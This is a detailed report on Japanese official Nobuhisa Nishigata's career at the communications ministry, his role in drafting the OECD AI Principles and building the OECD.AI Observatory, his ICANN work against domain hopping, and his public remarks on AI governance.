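# Nobuhisa Nishigata: career at Japan's communications ministry and work on AI policy at the OECD

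## Nishigata's career at the ministry since 1999

Nobuhisa Nishigata (西潟暢央) is a Japanese civil servant who worked on artificial intelligence policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris from 2017 to 2021. Outside those years, Nishigata's documented career, which runs from 1999 to mid-2024, was at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the posts ministry that preceded it. Most of that work concerned telephones, radio frequencies and broadcasting.

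Nishigata's given name is written in several ways in Latin script, though his name in Japanese characters is always the same. One MIC brochure has "Nobuhusa", "Nobuo" also appears in print, and the English biographies shorten it to "Nobu".

### MIC, the OECD and secondment

*2024 MIC Minister's New Year's Greeting* (Matsumoto, 2024) lists elections, the fire service, regional economies, the post, official statistics and the evaluation of public bodies among MIC's fields, alongside broadcasting and telecommunications. This odd mix dates from January 2001, when Japan merged its posts and telecommunications ministry with the ministry for local government and a management agency. The communications side regulates telecoms companies and broadcasters, allots radio frequencies and handles part of the country's AI policy. In *政策の最前線から* ("From the frontiers of policy"), an essay for a recruitment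 brochure of about 2016, Nishigata told students that although the ministry doesn't make programmes or sell smartphones, it has to decide who uses the airwaves, which are common property, and for what.

The OECD, by contrast, is an intergovernmental body that analyses policy and sets standards, most of them non-binding, and it cannot force governments to follow them. Its staff collect data, write reports and draft recommendations, which member governments decide whether to adopt.

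MIC officials go to the OECD on secondment, working there for some years before returning to the ministry. Sugimoto describes the experience in *国家公務員の国際機関等への派遣体験談*, a government collection of secondees' accounts. Sugimoto joined MIC in 2010, applied for a specific position at the OECD, and went to Paris in September 2024 as a policy analyst in its division for AI and emerging technologies. Requirements vary by post, but candidates can expect to send a CV, sit an interview and write a short essay on a related policy question.

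Sugimoto writes that both the OECD's product and its office took getting used to. A ministry makes rules and carries them out, whereas the OECD provides evidence and tools for others to use. In a Japanese ministry, several officials share a line of work in one large room and know what the others are doing. At the OECD, each analyst has a subject, a good deal of discretion and usually a separate office, so Sugimoto used lunches and coffee breaks to find out what the rest of the team was doing.

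Hokuto Nakagawa joined MIC in 2013, became a policy analyst at the OECD in August 2021 and returned to the ministry in July 2024 as a deputy director working on online abuse and false information. In the 2026 edition of *政策の最前線から*, Nakagawa recalls watching from Paris as other governments failed to find effective rules for the same problem. Nakagawa and Sugimoto both went to the OECD after Nishigata. Nishigata's own account of the OECD job begins with the arrival in July 2017 and doesn't cover the selection, so Nishigata may not have applied for the job as Sugimoto did.

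### The posts from 1999 to 2017

The fullest list of Nishigata's posts is in a later MIC recruitment brochure. It appears in the chapter *幅広いフィールドに羽ばたく* ("Officials playing an active role in various fields"), to which he contributed a page from Paris some time after June 2019. The list matches the earlier brochure's for every post that appears in both. The division names below are translations.

| From | Post |
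|---|---|
| April 1999 | Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, Cable Broadcasting Division |
| January 2001 | MIC, Regional Broadcasting Division |
| July 2001 | Study in the United States |
| August 2003 | Tariff Division, as a specialist; deputy director from August 2005 |
| July 2006 | Mobile Communications Division, deputy director |
| July 2008 | Terrestrial Broadcasting Division, deputy director |
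| August 2008 | Secretary to a parliamentary vice-minister |
| September 2009 | Regional Information Policy Office, deputy director |
| July 2011 | Broadcasting Policy Division, deputy director |
| June 2013 | Terrestrial Broadcasting Division, deputy director |
| July 2014 | Broadcasting Policy Division, senior deputy director |
| July 2015 | ICT Policy Division, senior deputy director |
| July 2017 | OECD Secretariat, Paris |

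Apart from the first day at work and the merger of January 2001, every change in the list falls between June and September, because the ministry reshuffles its staff each summer. This pattern is useful later in the report, where exact dates are missing. Nishigata also changed jobs often. Only the Tariff Division posting lasted three years, and it included a promotion. One job lasted a month. Four years in Paris on a single subject was a long time by comparison.

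Nishigata's first degree was a bachelor's in agriculture from the University of Tokyo. During the two years in the United States, Nishigata earned an MBA at the Peter Drucker School of Management, part of Claremont Graduate University in California. The OECD employed Nishigata as "economist and policy analyst", according to its profile page, *Nobuhisa Nishigata*, although Nishigata had not trained in economics or computing.

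For most of the years from 2005 to 2017 Nishigata was a deputy director (課長補佐), a more junior rank than the English title suggests. In the 2016 brochure, his colleague Ken Osawa describes the job as the front line of policy-making. He says a deputy director drafts policy, links the top of the organisation to the bottom, works behind the scenes for the politicians and negotiates with companies and other ministries. Osawa and Nishigata both reached the rank in their seventh year of service.

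Nishigata has written about two pieces of work from this period. The first was at the Mobile Communications Division. In 2007 MIC picked the companies that would run WiMAX, a wireless broadband technology that then looked like a serious alternative to the mobile phone networks. Many companies applied for the limited frequencies. The officials had to examine each business plan and publish how they were deciding, so that losing applicants could see that the choice was fair. People around the team compared the workload to a baseball drill in which a fielder has to take a thousand balls in a row. Nishigata tells the story with some pride, and adds that mobile phones have kept evolving in the ten years since.

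The other was "Wide FM", which lets listeners hear AM radio stations on the FM band. People relied most on radio in the first hours after the Kobe earthquake of 1995 and the Tohoku earthquake of 2011, since radios run on batteries and most cars have one. But AM broadcasting is vulnerable to tsunamis, and its signal is hard to pick up in built-up areas. MIC began looking for a remedy in 2013, and Nishigata, by then back in broadcasting, worked on the change to the law and the budget request. The essay's account of the project culminates in a visit to an electronics shop where the new radios were on sale.

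It is a recruiting essay, so it leaves out the disappointments. Both stories are about dividing or rearranging a shared technical resource under rules that outsiders can check, and getting many parties to accept the result. Nishigata describes the general problem as a conflict between keeping the technology safe for people who use it every day and not stifling the innovation that made it useful. The essay's examples are spam and cyberattacks.

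Nishigata's early posts, in cable and regional broadcasting, were entry-level jobs. The Tariff Division, another posting, deals with what telecoms operators charge. Nishigata also worked as secretary to one of MIC's three parliamentary vice-ministers, who is not named in the list. Parliamentary vice-ministers are members of parliament who serve as junior political appointees in a ministry. Nishigata's only posting on the local-government side of the ministry was in the Regional Information Policy Office, from 2009 to 2011.

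In July 2015 Nishigata moved to the ICT (information and communications technology) Policy Division, in the bureau that then handled MIC's international strategy. The ministry was preparing to show off Japanese technology to visitors at the 2020 Tokyo Olympics. In the only mention of AI in the 2016 essay, which comes in its account of this period, Nishigata remarked that machines might overtake the human brain by 2045 and that it was impossible for Nishigata to predict what society would look like then. Nishigata was still in the division in April 2016, when Japan's communications minister called for international guidelines on AI at a G7 meeting in Takamatsu. Neither brochure describes any part that Nishigata played in that proposal. Fifteen months later Nishigata moved to Paris to work on the AI programme that the OECD had started in response to it.

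### Return to Tokyo

Nishigata's posts after 2021 are harder to establish. No brochure lists them, and most of the information comes from short English biographies that share whole sentences. These probably come from a single text by Nishigata, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The OECD.AI profile lists Nishigata as a "senior planning officer" at MIC after the return from Paris. In October 2023, Nishigata showed a longer biography on a slide in *Greetings from Hosting Government* at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. It states that Nishigata "served as the Secretariat for the Info-Communications Council" during the same period. These may well be the same job, with the profile giving the rank and the biography describing the work.

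The council (情報通信審議会) is one of 14 advisory bodies on the organisation chart in MIC's recruitment guide, *先輩からのメッセージ 総合職採用案内2026*. Its members come from outside the ministry and advise the minister on communications policy, while officials do the secretarial work. In June 2022 it issued recommendations for ICT policy "toward 2030 and beyond". According to the biography, Nishigata published them, which is true in the sense that a secretariat prepares the papers and releases the text, but the recommendations are the council's. The biography doesn't describe their content.

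Nishigata next became director of the Computer Communications Division (データ通信課) in MIC's Telecommunications Bureau. Nishigata was in the post by March 2023, when *ＩＣＡＮＮ76 政府諮問委員会（GAC）会合報告* (Mochizuki, 2023) listed the division's director Nishigata among those who joined an international meeting online. The summer of 2022 is a reasonable guess for the start, given the ministry's calendar. The Kyoto biography lists three duties, none of them about AI: to handle the operation and governance of the internet, to oversee telecoms businesses, and to reinforce and "decentralize" digital infrastructure such as data centres, meaning to spread it over more of the country.

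Nishigata also worked on AI as vice-chair of the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance (WP-AIGO), in which delegates from national governments steer the organisation's AI policy work. Until 2021 Nishigata had been on the staff that carries out such work, and as vice-chair Nishigata helped direct former colleagues on behalf of the governments. The biographies that mention the role date from July and October 2023 and do not give its start or end dates.

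### Japan's seat at ICANN

As director, Nishigata also represented Japan on the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the world's domain names. This role is much better documented than the other one that came with the directorship. The committee advises ICANN's board, which makes the decisions, from governments' point of view. According to MIC's *ICANN81年次総会（GAC）の結果概要* (2024), 183 countries and territories and 39 international organisations belong to the committee.

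Japan's specific complaint at these meetings was about pirated manga. When a pirate site runs into trouble under one domain name, its operator gets another from the same registrar (a company that sells domain names) and carries on, which officials call domain hopping. ICANN's contract with registrars already required them to take "reasonable and prompt steps" when someone reported abuse. Mochizuki reports that at the March 2023 meeting, Japan complained that registrars were not doing this and asked ICANN to clarify or improve the clause.

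That summer ICANN consulted the public on new contract terms against abuse of the domain name system. Nishigata filed MIC's response on 20 July (Nishigata 2023). MIC welcomed the new obligations, asked ICANN to review regularly whether companies were meeting them, and requested a standard format for reports of malicious conduct. It also raised hopping again as a "remaining unsolved issue", saying the old clause was still too unclear for ICANN to enforce or for registrars to apply.

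Nishigata attended the next round in person, in Hamburg in October 2023. The Japanese side asked how guidance on the new terms would affect the old clause, and was told this was not yet settled. It also wanted more discussion of bringing other kinds of wrongdoing under the contracts, since the accepted definition of abuse covers things like phishing but not every illegal site. It was told, without any commitment, that future topics could be considered flexibly. Katayanagi (2023), in *ICANN78 政府諮問委員会（GAC）会合報告*, records these as Japan's interventions without naming the speaker. Japan had been pressing the point since March 2021, before Nishigata held the post. The new contract terms took effect in April 2024.

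Nishigata led the session on domain name abuse with the United States and the European Commission at the June 2024 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda. Speakers from African regulators and domain operators described a different problem from Japan's. They said that many people there bank by phone and that phishing is the urgent threat. Japan proposed holding similar sessions at later meetings so that other regions could share what works, and the committee included the proposal in its communiqué.

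Nishigata's last documented post is the division's directorship, as of the Kigali meeting in June 2024. Katayanagi (2024), in *ICANN80 政府諮問委員会（GAC）会合報告*, dated 25 July, lists Nishigata as director "at the time" (当時) and marks one of the division's deputy directors the same way, as one would expect just after a summer reshuffle. In November 2024 a new director, Onga, attended the ICANN meeting for the division.

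## Work on AI policy at the OECD, 2017 to 2021

Nishigata joined the OECD's AI programme in July 2017, eight months after its first public event. The programme's origins go back to the Takamatsu meeting in 2016.

### The proposal at Takamatsu

In mid-April 2016 The Japan Times (2016) reported that Japan would propose basic rules for AI research when the G7 ministers for information and communications met in Takamatsu at the end of the month. Sanae Takaichi, the MIC minister, was to present eight principles, including respect for human dignity and the protection of privacy, and call for further discussion with international organisations such as the OECD.

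Takaichi chaired the meeting, and the OECD sent a representative. According to Tsuchiya's *Towards AI Network Society* (2018), a set of slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Japan handed out a draft with the eight principles. Takaichi then proposed that the G7 lead an international discussion of guidelines for AI research and development, as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". The other countries agreed to discuss guidelines, but not to the eight principles. They adopted a charter, a joint declaration and an annex of joint actions, according to the ministry's *G7香川高松・情報通信大臣会合（伊勢志摩サミット・関係閣僚会合）報告* (2016).

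Writing from Paris in the recruitment brochure of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishigata calls the Takamatsu meeting the trigger (きっかけ) for the OECD's work. He says the OECD answered Takaichi's call with conferences and reports, which led to the OECD AI Principles of May 2019. He adds that many OECD and G20 countries came to share an approach to AI policy, with Japan taking the lead.

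Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, also credits Japan. He told Japan SPOTLIGHT in March 2024 that the work began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan", but he did not mention Takamatsu. Both men were addressing audiences who would welcome this account, since one was recruiting for MIC and the other was speaking to a Japanese magazine.

The OECD's own account from 2016 is better evidence. The OECD had held "technology foresight forums" since 2005 on subjects such as cloud computing and big data, and by 2016 it held one every two years, so a forum was due anyway. According to the OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016), member countries chose AI as the theme "with strong support" from MIC. The page cites the Takamatsu declaration, in which the ministers had agreed to promote research in fields including AI and to consider its wider social and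 economic effects. But it also cites a program's victory that year over one of the world's best Go players. Japan clearly pushed early for the OECD to take up AI, but it's hard to believe that the OECD would otherwise have ignored the subject for long.

### From the first forum to the Principles

The forum took place on 17 November 2016 and covered "applied AI", meaning systems built for specific tasks. It set aside machines with general human-like intelligence as a more distant prospect. Three of the eleven invited speakers came from Japanese institutions.

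Japan kept pressing for guidelines, and its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) listed drafting them with the OECD as a priority in its follow-up to Takamatsu. A MIC advisory group finished a draft for such talks in July 2017, the month Nishigata arrived in Paris. By then the eight principles had become nine, all addressed to developers: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability.

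In October 2017 the OECD and MIC held a two-day conference in Paris called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies". According to the OECD's summary, *AI*, the speakers broadly agreed that AI's rapid development called for national and international policy frameworks. That December Nishigata and Karine Perset, an OECD economist, organised a session under the same title at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. About 120 people attended. Perset told them that the OECD was beginning its analysis and planned to consider high-level principles, according to the forum's *AI* (2017).

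In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy, made up of government delegates, agreed to set up an expert group to work out what AI principles should cover. Delegations nominated some of the experts and OECD staff invited others. More than 50 people from ministries, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society groups took part, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019.

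On 10 October 2018, while the group was still at work, Perset and Nishigata briefed a network of parliamentarians. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), the slides for the briefing, had a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI", which governments had not yet approved. The slides sorted the candidate principles into three groups: general values, rules for designing and operating AI, and principles for government policy. The final text has two parts. The rest of the briefing was an introduction to AI and its economics, including a rise in AI's share of private equity investment in start-ups from 3% in 2011 to 12%.

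The committee developed a draft from the expert group's proposal, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The OECD Council, in which the member governments take decisions, adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes these steps but doesn't name anyone who wrote the text. All 36 countries that then belonged to the OECD signed up. So did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

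A month later, G20 digital ministers meeting in Tsukuba agreed on non-binding G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's, and the leaders welcomed them in Osaka. The G20 includes countries outside the OECD, such as China, Russia and Indonesia. Nishigata points out that the G20 text quotes the OECD's wording. According to the OECD's *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), the G20 supported the five principles but only "took note of" the five recommendations on national policy and international cooperation.

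### The ten points and their legal force

The first five points are principles for everyone with a role in AI or affected by it, and the other five are recommendations to governments. The headings below are shortened from the current version.

| Heading | What the text asks for |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities |
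| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Respect these throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as human oversight |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Let people know when they are dealing with AI, and let those it harms challenge the result |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe even under foreseeable misuse, and be able to override, repair or retire them |
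| 1.5 Accountability | Make data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every stage |
| 2.1 Research and development | Consider long-term public funding, and encourage private investment |
| 2.2 An inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem | Foster access to data, computing power and connections |
| 2.3 An enabling, interoperable governance and policy environment | Consider controlled trials, adapt the rules and cooperate with other jurisdictions |
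| 2.4 Human capacity and the labour market | Teach people the skills they need, and support workers whom AI displaces |
| 2.5 International cooperation | Share knowledge, and promote common technical standards and comparable statistics |

The OECD Council's Recommendations are not legally binding, unlike its Decisions, which bind every member that doesn't abstain. A Recommendation is a political commitment, and the OECD expects the countries that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. Much of the wording of the AI Recommendation would be difficult to enforce even if it were binding. For example, developers and users should explain a system's output "where feasible and useful", and governments should do several things only "as appropriate".

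Sheehan explains that instead of enforcing the text, the OECD relies on governments to report what they do, where others can see it, and on periodic reviews of how they apply the text. The drafting of a non-binding text still matters because a parliament can copy the wording into law, which makes it binding. Sheehan's example is the European Union's AI Act, which incorporates the OECD's definition of an AI system.

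The Council has revised the Recommendation twice, both times after Nishigata left the OECD's staff. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to clarify that the definition covers systems that generate content and to reflect that some systems keep changing after release. Delegates had approved the new definition in October at a joint session of the digital committee and WP-AIGO. Nishigata was vice-chair of WP-AIGO that month, but the OECD's account of the revision names no individuals.

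The May 2024 revision was broader. It added passages on disinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, as well as the point about overriding or retiring a dangerous system. It also added the word "interoperable" to the heading of recommendation 2.3, which in 2019 had referred only to an enabling policy environment. The OECD now counts 47 adherents, including the European Union.

### The OECD.AI Policy Observatory

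The parliamentarians heard in 2018 that the Observatory would open in 2019. It opened on 27 February 2020 as a public website with a database of national AI strategies, policies and other initiatives. Governments can add to and update their entries, and visitors can compare countries. By March 2024, according to Sheehan, it held more than 1,000 entries from 70 countries and jurisdictions. The site also tracks research investment, venture capital, AI skills and the requirements in job advertisements. From the start, some of the data came from outside the OECD, with Microsoft and LinkedIn among the first partners.

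The Observatory is mainly useful to governments for comparing policies. At the launch Makiko Yamada, a vice-minister at MIC, said that officials discussing a policy need to be able to cite what other countries do, and that they could now look it up online. Her claim is plausible, though she was a supporter speaking on the day it opened. A more concrete case is the OECD's 2020 report for the G20, which took its examples for India and the European Union from the Observatory. The number of entries is a weak measure of success, because governments supply much of the information themselves and a listed policy may have achieved little.

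### What the documents credit to Nishigata

Nishigata's biographies cover his four years in Paris in a sentence or two. His OECD.AI profile says he was "engaged in the formulation" of the Principles and the creation of the Observatory. His 2023 Kyoto slides describe his work on the Principles more specifically, mentioning "the scoping process and the development". He describes his role most modestly in the essay he wrote in Paris. He says there that his job was mainly to analyse AI's effects on society and the economy and follow national policies, and calls the work that led to the Principles a valuable experience from which he learned a lot.

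The publications best fit a modest account of Nishigata's role. His most substantial credit is in *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a book the OECD published in June 2019. Its acknowledgements name Perset, Nishigata and Aranda as "core authors", with Perset also in charge of editing and coordination. Seven other people researched and drafted parts of the book, and government delegates commented on the text and amended it. The acknowledgements don't show which core author wrote which chapter, so no particular finding can be traced to Nishigata. They also thank MIC for supporting the project but don't specify what kind of support it gave.

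There is less evidence for the scoping work. The catalogue entry for *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, the paper that presents the expert group's deliberations, lists only the OECD as author. That is normal for a group's paper and doesn't count against Nishigata's involvement. The 2018 briefing shows that he was presenting the scoping work to outsiders while it was under way, which gives the biographies some support. Nothing in these documents links him to a particular principle or phrase, and governments, not the staff, made the decisions at each stage.

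Nishigata was not the only person from MIC on the OECD's staff. The proposal for the 2017 session at the Internet Governance Forum lists Yuki Yokomori as a MIC official seconded to the OECD, and Nishigata only under the OECD.

Nishigata was part of the team that built the Observatory, which Perset ran, judging by the record of a meeting held as it opened. According to the OECD (2020), he and three other staff members, Perset, Luis Aranda and Laura Galindo, previewed the site for a new network of AI experts on 26 February, the day before the launch. He and Perset also introduced a working session on putting the Principles into practice. At the launch, Perset presented the platform as the Observatory's administrator, together with the head of the division, Audrey Plonk.

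Nishigata's other main credit is as a drafter of *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021), a June 2021 paper on how governments were carrying out the five recommendations. Perset again coordinated. He and his co-drafters worked from the Observatory's database, which then covered more than 60 countries, and from 24 case studies that a group of experts had discussed in online meetings. They found that some governments gave AI to an existing ministry, while others set up a new body for it. A shorter note from the same spring, *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021), covers similar ground, but Nishigata is not credited on it.

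The longer paper also needed the approval of governments, which the digital committee gave on 15 April 2021. The committee's chair, Yoichi Iida, was a MIC official who had presented Japan's AI policy to the experts in January. Another MIC official was among the drafters, who again thanked the ministry for its support.

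## What Nishigata has said in public about AI governance

Nishigata's fullest statement on AI policy in his own words is the essay from Paris in the recruitment brochure of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. His other known statements are his 2023 slides on the G7 and his remarks on a panel in Kyoto that October. He was a serving official throughout, and he mostly presented the positions of his government, the G7 or the OECD.

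### The essay from Paris

Nishigata tells the brochure's student readers that people expect AI to make their lives more convenient and the economy richer, but that some are uneasy about how fast the technology is moving. He says that misuse and abuse must of course (もちろん) be prevented. He then asks, without answering, how people should learn to use AI well and what part governments and their policies should play. He writes that the OECD will keep analysing data, publishing the results and talking to companies, academics, civil society and governments.

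He is clearer about how non-binding agreements work. He writes that the OECD AI Principles become a policy standard because people in business, universities, civil society and government refer to them. His example is the G20's use of the OECD's wording. This shows governments adopting each other's language, but not that any company or ministry later changed how it treated AI. It was probably too early to tell when he wrote the essay.

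Nishigata ends the essay by discussing Japan's place in international debates on AI and other shared problems. He thinks a country of Japan's standing should take part more actively and on its own initiative, and he says he can feel how much other countries expect of it. This message suits a ministry that recruits people for international work, but the remark about expectations is also a first-hand impression, since he was working with other countries' officials at the time.

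In the essay, he marks only one sentence as personal (私個人としても, "for me personally too"), where he says how much he had learned from the work on the Principles. He does not distinguish any policy opinion of his own from the ministry's or the OECD's.

### The G7's case for interoperability

In 2023 Japan held the G7 presidency and was due to host the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October. Nishigata's slides, *Greetings from Hosting Government*, explain what the G7 had agreed on AI that spring. Despite the title, he probably didn't show them in Kyoto, because the latest event they mention is the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May, and a speaker in October would have had newer developments to report.

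The slides' file number on the forum's website also suggests an earlier date. It falls between the numbers of two papers from the forum's Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, a group of volunteers from governments, companies and civil society. The Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Meeting III Summary Report* (2023) covers an online meeting on 4 July, and *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (Internet Governance Forum, 2023) is a set of slides for the network's sixth meeting, on 6 September. Nishigata most likely spoke at an online meeting between those dates. One of his slides is about AI and gender, one of the network's topics. The biography on the slides would then date from that summer too.

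Most of the text comes from the declaration that the G7's digital ministers issued in Takasaki, Japan, at the end of April 2023. Nishigata says their working group concentrated on interoperability, the aim that different countries' AI rules and tools should work together without being identical. The ministers accepted that G7 members would regulate AI in different ways, although they all wanted it to be trustworthy. Anyone who builds or sells AI in several countries therefore has to satisfy several sets of rules.

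The ministers sought to fix this with what they called "tools for trustworthy AI". The term covers the rules themselves, technical standards, risk assessments, audits and possibly certificates. If countries use comparable tools, officials in one country can understand a test carried out in another. Suppose a Japanese company has checked a recruitment program for bias and wants to sell it in Germany. If the check followed a shared standard, the German authorities could understand the result without repeating the work, though they could still decide that German law required more.

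The ministers wanted international standards bodies to write the technical standards through a process led by the private sector. They praised the OECD for mapping what the various frameworks had in common. They also adopted an action plan, in which they promised a workshop on auditing, certification and similar tools, and suggestions for supporting small companies that operate across borders. The plan also included getting developing and emerging economies to adopt the OECD AI Principles.

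This approach suits a government that prefers light regulation, because it doesn't require anyone to pass a stricter law. It is also fairly modest, because shared tests mainly help countries that want roughly the same thing but check for it differently. They can't resolve a disagreement where one country bans a use of AI and another allows it.

The slides also show how the Hiroshima AI Process began. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was spreading quickly. The ministers at Takasaki planned further talks on topics including copyright, transparency and disinformation, and saw a need to take stock of the technology "in the near term". Nishigata says the discussion then "escalated" to the heads of government, who met in Hiroshima the following month. They changed the timing to "immediately" and told their ministers to set up the process for talks by the end of the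 year. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that carries out practical projects, were to help.

All of this is the G7's position, mostly in its own words. Nishigata chose the extracts and wrote the short summaries between them, but he didn't say whether he thought the approach would work.

### Nishigata's remarks in Kyoto

The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence held its public session in Kyoto's main hall on the morning of 11 October 2023. The network grew out of the 2022 Internet Governance Forum in Addis Ababa and had just published its first report, which covered interoperability, gender and race, and the environment. Nishigata isn't on the speaker list in the forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but the session report on the same page lists him as a panellist for the Government of Japan. He spoke for about eleven minutes,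 longer than any other panellist, according to *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an event page on the digital policy website Digital Watch.

Digital Watch used software to generate its summary from a recording and warns that it can't guarantee the summary's accuracy. The warning is justified, since the page calls Nishigata "Nobuo" and gets the network's name wrong in two ways. The forum's own report is shorter and tidier, but its editors used text from the same software, so a point that appears in both has only one source. The summaries are good enough for the gist of what Nishigata said but shouldn't be used for his wording.

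His main theme was that governments have to balance regulation against innovation. According to Digital Watch, he said Japan prioritised innovation in the G7's discussions because its labour force is shrinking and it needs AI to sustain its economy. He had described a similar conflict over telecommunications in the 2016 brochure. He also talked about risks and called human rights, safety, accountability and explainability fundamental. All four are themes of the OECD AI Principles.

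The demographic argument is a strong reason for Japan to want AI but a weaker reason to regulate it lightly. A hospital short of nurses may adopt a system sooner if someone has had to prove it safe, and in its action plan the G7 treats trust as helping innovation. Whether rules speed up adoption or slow it down depends on what they require, and the summaries don't show Nishigata discussing this.

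The preference for innovation was the government's, whatever Nishigata thought privately. BTW Media's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) grouped Japan with the United States and countries in Southeast Asia as taking a "more hands-off approach" than the European Union. Nishigata's MIC colleague Iida moderated another Kyoto forum session, on generative AI. He said in his introduction that it would deal with opportunities and challenges but focus mainly on the opportunities, according to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholoder cooperation to maximize benefits of genAI* (2023).

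Nishigata also reported on the Hiroshima AI Process, which was still under negotiation. The G7 governments were drafting a code of conduct for companies to follow, though both summaries describe it as a code "from the private sector", which could suggest that companies would write it. According to Digital Watch, he mentioned hard negotiations and some talk of responding to false information with watermarks, which are signals hidden in AI-generated material so that others can detect where it came from. The summary suggests that he supported the code, as one would expect of an official from the country chairing the talks.

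Nishigata argued that AI changes too quickly for a rigid global system and that each government needs room to adapt. Digital Watch also reports that he called for an AI treaty that isn't strict, but this is doubtful. The forum's report includes the point about adapting to national needs but doesn't mention a treaty, and it would have been odd for a Japanese official to propose one while his government was negotiating a voluntary code. "Treaty" may be a loose paraphrase of something vaguer. The rest of the remark is close to the G7 position on his slides.

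According to the forum's report, Japan also sees technical standards as the key to aligning different countries' approaches. An audience member pointed out that regulators increasingly use these standards to implement their rules, so political choices end up in committees where people need technical knowledge to take part. The questioner wanted more training so that a wider range of people could join. Wider participation matters even more if the private sector leads the committees, as the G7 ministers wanted.

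Nishigata's most specific suggestion was about the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He said the G7's discussions of AI policy lacked their perspective and that the network's report could help to supply it, for example by showing how interoperability might work in each region. In its action plan, the G7 had instead mostly envisaged developing countries adopting principles that the OECD had already written. The organisers included his suggestion in the session's key takeaways. Of his remarks, it is the most likely to be his own view because it is somewhat critical of the G7, but he was speaking for Japan and neither summary marks it as personal.

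### The other panellists

Owen Larter of Microsoft was the panellist whose views were closest to Nishigata's. He supported the G7 code and wanted a coherent global framework that included standards, and he offered the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model. Xing Li of Tsinghua University worried that early regulation of generative AI would hold back research. He thought AI governance could learn from the internet, where ICANN has one task and a separate organisation works on technical compatibility.

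Others focused on people whom AI was already harming. Sarayu Natarajan, founder of the Aapti Institute, wanted concrete legal protections against false information because generative AI has made it so cheap to produce. She also spoke about workers in the Global South who label training data for AI systems, often using categories that Western companies have chosen. José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, who founded a Brazilian policy laboratory, described biometric surveillance that automates racism in Brazil's criminal justice system, and said civil society groups there wanted to ban some systems. He linked the deaths of delivery drivers to the time pressure that platforms put on them.

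Pereira also feared a race to the bottom, in which countries competing for advantage weaken their protections. This is a serious objection to letting each government adapt the rules to local needs, because a government could use the same freedom to regulate companies more lightly than its neighbours do. Interoperability might help a little, since comparable tests would make weak protection easier to spot, but a voluntary code cannot stop a government that wants to compete in this way.

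Neither summary records a reply from Nishigata to Pereira on surveillance or the race to the bottom, or to Natarajan on the workers who label data. He may have replied, because both summaries group the remarks by speaker and leave out most of the back-and-forth. On labour, he talked about a shortage of workers, while Pereira and Natarajan were concerned with how companies treat the workers they have. On false information, he pointed to the code and watermarking, but Natarajan wanted legislation. The difference matters because a person who sets out to deceive can choose a system that adds no watermark, and a code for developers doesn't give the victim any legal remedy.

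Nishigata and Pereira agreed about the gap concerning the Global South but differed over how to fill it. Nishigata wanted the G7 to draw on the network's report. This would make the G7 better informed, but its members would still make the decisions. Pereira wanted countries of the Global South to press their own interests, and suggested doing so through the G20 and BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa.

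### After the Kyoto panel

Nishigata's last known public statements on AI were on the Kyoto panel. His documented work in 2024 concerned domain names, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) had other people to speak about AI. MIC organised a session on AI governance at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway in June 2025. MIC's *IGF2025ノルウェーでの総務省の対応* (2025) names only two officials, Imagawa and Iida, although others attended.

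The Hiroshima AI Process continued after Japan's G7 presidency. The G7 published its voluntary code on 30 October 2023, less than three weeks after the panel. In May 2024 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced a Friends Group to bring in more countries (Government of Japan, *Co-creation of the Flow of Change*, 2024). GPAI has since merged with the OECD, an OECD official explained at the 2025 forum (Digital Watch, *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion*, 2025). Progress on interoperability looks slow. In 2025, two years after the G7 ministers had praised the OECD for mapping the different frameworks, experts working with GPAI's Tokyo centre were still proposing new ways to map them (ITU Association of Japan, 2025). At home, Japan kept regulation light, and its May 2025 law promotes AI and sets no penalties for companies. Its leaders now talk more about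 severe risks. In November 2026 Sanae Takaichi, who had made the Takamatsu proposal in 2016 and is now prime minister, told a meeting hosted by France that advanced AI brings new security problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control. She still wanted countries to encourage innovation while they deal with the risks, and said that Japan aims to host an AI summit soon (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026).
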